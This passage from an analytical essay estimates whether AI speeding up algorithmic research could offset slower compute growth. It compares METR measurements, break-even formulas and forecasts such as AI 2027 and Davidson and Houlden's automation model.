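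AI could also have helped clear the backlog, for instance by finding faults in the training software, so gw's argument does not rule out a contribution from AI. But the loss curve alone is weak evidence for a large contribution, as the argument shows, and gw is right that METR should have discussed this explanation.

### One large jump or a faster trend

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, has questioned whether the jump at Mythos Preview was as large as it appeared. Anthropic calculates AECI itself, and if it optimises its models more heavily for the tests in its own index, their scores will rise faster than their performance on independent tests. Mythos is also larger than the company's Opus models. Moving to a larger size can raise the score once without changing the long-term rate of progress, but a line fitted through the jump will still be steeper.

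The lower estimate for all developers and the lack of a break in Epoch's and METR's own indexes in early 2026 are both consistent with this doubt. However, those indexes cover public models, and they were compared only with the timing of OpenAI's fall in loss. dprkay adds that the index might tend to produce straight lines anyway, because people design new benchmarks in response to the models they have.

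dprkay refitted METR's graph to test the idea of a jump. In a fit with a sudden rise at Mythos and a new slope afterwards, scores climbed 1.63 times as fast after the rise as before it. The ratio was 1.69 when the new slope began ten weeks after the first version of Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from the model. The jump accounts for some of METR's 1.9x, but most of the acceleration remains.

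Leaving out the Mythos models did not remove it either. The Opus models' scores alone rose by about 35 points a year, faster than the trend with Mythos included. This might be a temporary effect of distillation, since Anthropic can now use Mythos to train its smaller models, and dprkay expects either the Opus trend to flatten or the Mythos trend to steepen. METR's finding on training compute is another argument against the idea that model size alone explains the gain, although dprkay points out that METR may have been referring only to the change in slope.

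These refits use the same AECI scores, so they cannot resolve Naam's doubt about the tests. Independent results on Anthropic's unreleased models would help most, because the case for a faster trend depends on those models. The available evidence suggests that a lasting acceleration at Anthropic is more likely than a single jump, but it could easily be closer to 1.5x than to 2x.

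## Comparing the required speedup with measurements and forecasts

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved while the company's training compute was still growing quickly. The required multiplier of 1.9 applies only to the speed of algorithmic progress after compute growth has slowed. To compare the two, we can ask how much AI would have to raise the overall pace of improvement before the slowdown, with compute still on trend, for its help to offset the slower compute growth afterwards.

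### The break-even pace

Let *s* be the share of past growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, that came from algorithms. Training compute supplied the rest, 1 − *s*. If AI makes algorithms improve *m* times as fast while compute stays on trend, the overall pace is

*P* = *s* × *m* + (1 − *s*)

A fall in compute growth from C_old to C_new removes part of the second term. AI help covers the loss if it has already raised the pace by the same amount, so the break-even pace is

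*P* = 1 + (1 − *s*) × (1 − log C_new / log C_old)

Putting the required multiplier into the first formula gives the same result.

In the main case, compute growth falls from 4x to 1.49x a year. The logarithm of 1.49 is 29% of the logarithm of 4, so compute's contribution to progress falls by 71%. If algorithms improved 3x a year, *s* is 0.44 and compute supplied 56% of past progress. The slowdown then removes 0.56 × 0.71, or 40%, of the old pace, and the break-even pace is 1.4. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, as Redwood Research estimates, the slowdown removes 24% and the break-even pace is 1.24.

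Disagreement about the unaided rate of algorithmic progress affects the break-even pace less than the required multiplier. As that rate rises from 2x to 10x a year, the required multiplier falls from 2.4 to 1.4 and the break-even pace falls from 1.47 to 1.27.

If compute growth slowed only to 2.5x a year, the break-even pace would be 1.19, or 1.11 with Redwood's share. If compute stopped growing, it would be 1.56, or 1.33 with Redwood's share.

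The pace that would remain after the slowdown is the measured pace minus the loss. If algorithms supply 44% of progress, a pace of 1.7 would fall to 1.3, and a pace of 1.2 would fall to 0.8.

### Measured speedups against the break-even pace

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project estimates a 1.7x speedup due to AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), well above both 1.4 and 1.24. If that estimate is right, AI was already helping enough by November 2026 to offset the initial slowdown in the main case.

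If AI caused half of the doubling, in logarithmic terms, the speedup due to AI is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. This is almost exactly the speedup needed to break even if algorithms supplied 44% of past progress, and well above what is needed if they supplied two thirds.

METR would not have been surprised by a true pace as low as 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its speedup is 1.24, which falls short with the first share and only just breaks even with Redwood's. Under the same assumption, the estimate of 1.4 based on models from all developers gives a speedup of 1.32, which is still enough only with Redwood's share.

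The slower the measured pace, the more of it AI has to explain:

- If the pace has doubled, AI must account for 40% of the increase, or 24% with Redwood's share.
- If the pace is 1.4, AI must account for 99% of the increase, or 59%.
- If the pace is 1.3, even the whole increase is too small, though 79% would be enough with Redwood's share.

The other proposed causes of the acceleration could also offset a slowdown, but only if they lasted. Two of them, extra compute for experiments and a late gain from reinforcement learning, would probably fade when chips became scarce.

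We can also use Redwood's exponent of 0.55 to convert estimates of labour uplift into an overall pace of progress. Depending on algorithms' share of progress, Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55x for April 2026 gives a pace of 1.12 to 1.18, which is too low to offset slower growth in compute. Kwa's estimate of 2.5x, based on code output, gives 1.29 to 1.44, which is enough only if algorithms account for most of the progress.

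The 12x gain that Anthropic's staff reported informally in the autumn would give a pace of 2.3 to 2.9, which is more than METR's central estimate for all causes combined. Either the staff overstated their gains, or reaching a given pace takes more help from AI than Redwood's formula implies, because the easy ideas are gone, as Cotra supposes.

AI's contribution also seems to have grown quickly. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI sped up progress 1.2x in May 2026 and 1.7x in November. With the 44% share, these figures imply that AI was adding half as much progress as the slowdown would remove in May, and 1.8 times as much in November. Whether AI offsets the slowdown therefore depends on the month as well as the method, and low estimates from the spring are consistent with AI offsetting it by the autumn.

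### How long the speedup would be enough

A pass in November 2026 applies to one company at one moment, whereas a compute slowdown would affect all developers. The evidence for an acceleration is weaker outside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic's compute for experiments was also probably still growing quickly, whereas in the main case a worsening shortage of this compute would slow research by a factor of 1.56 each year.

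Suppose the slowdown starts when AI is speeding up overall progress 1.7x. With the 44% share, the algorithmic multiplier is 2.6 and the labour uplift behind it is about 5.6. If that uplift stopped growing, the multiplier would drop below the required 1.9 after about eight months. With Redwood's share, the multiplier would start at about 2.1 and drop below the required 1.4 after about eleven months.

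Under the Jones model fitted earlier, in which ideas also run out, the same speedup would offset the slowdown for only two and a half to five months. That model may be too pessimistic, but even eight to eleven months is short compared with a slowdown that could last years.

AI's help therefore has to keep growing. By the earlier estimates, it has to grow about 2.2x a year to make up for missing experiments alone, or 9x a year if ideas also run out. The gains that Anthropic's staff reported between August 2025 and autumn 2026 rose roughly 6x a year, which would be fast enough for the first requirement but not the second. The comparison is loose, and the gains came while Anthropic's stock of chips was growing.

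### AI 2027's progress multipliers

Future AI systems could speed up research much more. AI 2027 gives a multiplier for each of four milestones:

- 5 for a superhuman coder. A company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder.
- 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher at everything in AI research and has the same advantages in speed and numbers.
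- 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than the best human researcher.
- 2,000 for artificial superintelligence, which is vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task.

The first value comes from a breakdown of the research process. Superhuman coders would make programming about 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. The forecast estimates that smaller experiments, better priorities and less wasted compute would bring the total gain to 5x. The value of 25 is based mainly on surveys of AI researchers.

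These multipliers apply only to algorithms, so they need no conversion for the share of compute. But they are relative to people working without AI on a fixed stock of hardware, who might progress more slowly than researchers did when compute was growing. Suppose that half of algorithmic progress depends on compute growth, the assumption that earlier raised the main-case requirement from 1.9 to 3.0. With no compute growth, people would improve algorithms only 1.7x a year. AI would then have to make progress 4.5 times as fast to keep effective compute growing 12x a year. The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 is just above this requirement, which is higher than the main case's.

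The larger multipliers are harder to compare with historical progress. AI 2027 estimates that people working with fixed hardware would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years. Part of the speedup therefore goes into solving harder problems, so a multiplier of 250 does not mean that algorithms would improve 250 times as fast as they did in 2024.

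The forecast depends heavily on judgement, as its disclaimer acknowledges. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later clarified in *AI 2027* that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project found that AI's contribution to research was behind the scenario's pace, mainly because the group had revised its estimate for early 2025. By November 2026, the group thought the contribution was five months ahead of the scenario.

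### Davidson and Houlden's forecast for full automation

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) consider AI that could replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much research labour. They forecast that software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

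They arrived at this range by comparing several methods:

| Method | Speedup of software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers estimate the total gain | 10x |
| The same researchers estimate each source of gain separately | 28x |
| Researchers estimate how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them down | 21x |
| Simple economic formula | 15x |

In the economic formula, labour and experiment compute matter equally, and extra copies add less than extra speed. Thirty times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, and a thirtyfold increase in thinking speed makes it another 5.5 times as fast, for a combined speedup of about 15 times.

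Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements. Their first figure, 10, is also slightly high by the formula used here. They got it by doubling the five researchers' average, a fivefold overall pace, because they assume software supplies half of progress. If compute was still contributing its usual half, software would have to improve only 9 times as fast to reach that pace.

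Even if there is a cap on how much labour alone can speed up algorithmic progress, the speedup would initially be large enough. Under the CES formula with equal weights, 900 times the labour speeds up algorithmic progress about 10x if the cap is 32x, and 4.8x if it is 5.7x. Both exceed the 1.9x required in the main case.

"Software" in their model includes data, fine-tuning and techniques that let a model reason for longer, so it is somewhat broader than algorithmic progress. Their multiplier can still be compared almost directly with the required speedup, because it is a ratio of two rates of the same kind. Even their lowest value, 2, meets the requirement in the main case. If compute stopped growing and algorithms had accounted for 44% of past progress, the required speedup would be 2.3, and about 95% of their distribution would meet it.

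Whether the speedup lasts depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. As better AI does more research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The median estimate of *r* is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

With *r* at 0.4, the initial speedup fades quickly. If the speedup starts at 8 and their other parameters take middle values, software improves on average about 1.9 times as fast as before over the first year, but only 0.4 times as fast in the second. Offsetting a complete stop in compute growth takes a multiplier of 2 if software supplies half of progress, so the first year nearly makes up for the stop, but the second falls far short. A large speedup when AI takes over research therefore does not guarantee that it can offset a long slowdown.

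Across the whole range of values, Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that AI would compress at least three years of overall progress into one year or less, and a 20% chance for ten years of progress. Both estimates assume that compute stops growing after automation, so in most of their simulations AI more than offsets the slowdown for at least a year. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its inputs depend on a few researchers' guesses about AI systems that did not exist.

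### Forecasts that give dates instead of speeds

Lifland and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They used a looser definition than in 2025. Under the new definition, a company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI and keep a team of the world's best human researchers. This definition does not specify the number of AI researchers or their speed, so the earlier multiplier of 25 does not apply to it.

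Their methods give different dates:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027.
- Extending a graph of how much of Anthropic's research is automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the labour uplift that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7x speedup gives a median of February 2027.

The last method is the least convincing because the same model failed to predict the speedup. Less than three months earlier, even in the group's most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speedup of 1.7x or more by November 2026 was less than 4%. A model that missed by this much may have the wrong structure, and selecting the runs that turned out to fit does not correct that. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, but most of them ignore further speedup from automation, and all of them rely on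 data from a period of rapid compute growth.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), his median date for full automation is 2040. He gives a 10–20% chance to a "software-only singularity" within three years, in which AI improves itself very quickly on a fixed stock of chips. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil has moved toward earlier dates since a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, when he expected the full automation of remote work to take about 30 years.

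Erdil does not forecast a multiplier, but he loosely describes the singularity as ten years of progress in six months, which is 20 times the previous overall pace. To reach that pace with no growth in compute, algorithms would have to improve 30 to 45 times as fast as before, depending on their share of past progress. Someone could doubt that this will happen by 2029 and still think AI will speed up algorithms enough to offset a compute slowdown. So although his forecast shows that he strongly doubts a 30-fold speedup by then, it is little evidence about whether he expects a twofold one.

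Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects more directly to the fast forecasts. He compares the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from test scores. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as those measured at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

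If the ratio between task lengths on tests and in real work were constant, AI would improve at the same pace on both, with real work lagging by a fixed time. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half if task length doubles every 3.5 months. But Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026, so AI was improving more slowly at the company's real work than on tests. This weakens the case for applying METR's result to research in general, because METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks. However, task length does not convert into an algorithmic multiplier, and a few months of data from one company are not enough to establish a trend.

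### Required, measured and forecast multipliers

The table converts the figures into algorithmic multipliers where their definitions allow it. The last column compares each one with the main case.

| Figure | Multiplier if algorithms supplied 44% of past progress | Multiplier if they supplied two thirds | Enough at the start of the main case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required if compute growth falls to 2.5x | 1.4 | 1.2 | |
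| Required if it falls to 1.49x | 1.9 | 1.4 | |
| Required if it stops | 2.3 | 1.5 | |
| Greenblatt, labour uplift of 1.55x | 1.3 | 1.3 | No |
| Kwa, labour uplift of 2.5x | 1.7 | 1.7 | Only with two thirds |
| METR, pace of 1.3, 80% due to AI | 1.5 | 1.4 | Breaks even with two thirds |
| METR, pace of 1.4 for all developers, 80% due to AI | 1.7 | 1.5 | Only with two thirds |
| Half of a doubling due to AI | 1.9 | 1.6 | Yes, but barely with 44% |
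| Lifland and colleagues, speedup of 1.7x due to AI | 2.6 | 2.1 | Yes |
| AI 2027, superhuman coder | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Davidson and Houlden, full automation | 8 (2 to 32) | 8 (2 to 32) | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues, superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
| Erdil, full automation around 2040 | Not given | Not given | Unknown |

The measured speedups are close enough to the required speedup that reasonable people could disagree about whether AI already provides it. The forecast speedups are far above the requirement, but they are for AI systems that developers have not built yet.

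### Whether automation or the slowdown comes first

A slowdown that begins before AI can do most research could delay the systems that would have offset it. Suppose, for illustration, that those systems need 100 times today's effective compute. At 1.7 times the old pace of 12x a year, developers would reach that level in 13 months.

If growth in training and experiment compute fell to 1.49x today and the labour uplift stayed at its current level, they would need about two years. If the slowdown began a year from now instead, they would already have covered 92% of the distance on a logarithmic scale, and the slowdown would delay them by less than a month.

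The length of the delay depends heavily on how much more effective compute the systems need. If they needed 1,000 times today's effective compute, developers would reach it in 20 months with compute growing on trend, but an immediate slowdown would stretch that to more than three years. Both examples leave out ideas getting harder to find, which would lengthen the delay, and AI getting better at helping with research along the way, which would shorten it.

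The AI Futures Model runs described earlier show the same pattern on a larger scale. In them, a freeze in compute delays automated coding far less if it starts in 2029 than if it starts in 2027.

If AI research is automated before compute growth slows, the research speedup would at first be much larger than needed to offset the slowdown. If algorithms improved 8 times as fast, the median from Davidson and Houlden, and compute grew only 1.49x a year, overall progress would be 3.7 to 5.4 times as fast as before. Developers might also earn enough from the automated systems to keep buying chips, which would postpone the slowdown.

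Compute growth still matters after automation because it affects whether the surplus lasts. Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate of *r* from 4 to 3 because researchers would no longer get more compute for experiments each year, then to 1.7 because researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not keep finding algorithms that work only at larger scale. They finally lowered it to 1.2 to account for diminishing returns. Without the two reductions for compute, the same method would give about 2.8. Freezing compute therefore lowers their median from a value that implies strong acceleration to one only slightly above the point where progress starts to fade.

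The forecasts differ on whether research will be automated before compute growth slows. A large slowdown from chip supply or spending is most likely around 2028 to 2030. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, AI will be doing most research before that slowdown begins. If Erdil's median of 2040 is right, compute growth will probably have been slow for about a decade before full automation, and partly automated research would have to offset the slower growth throughout that decade.
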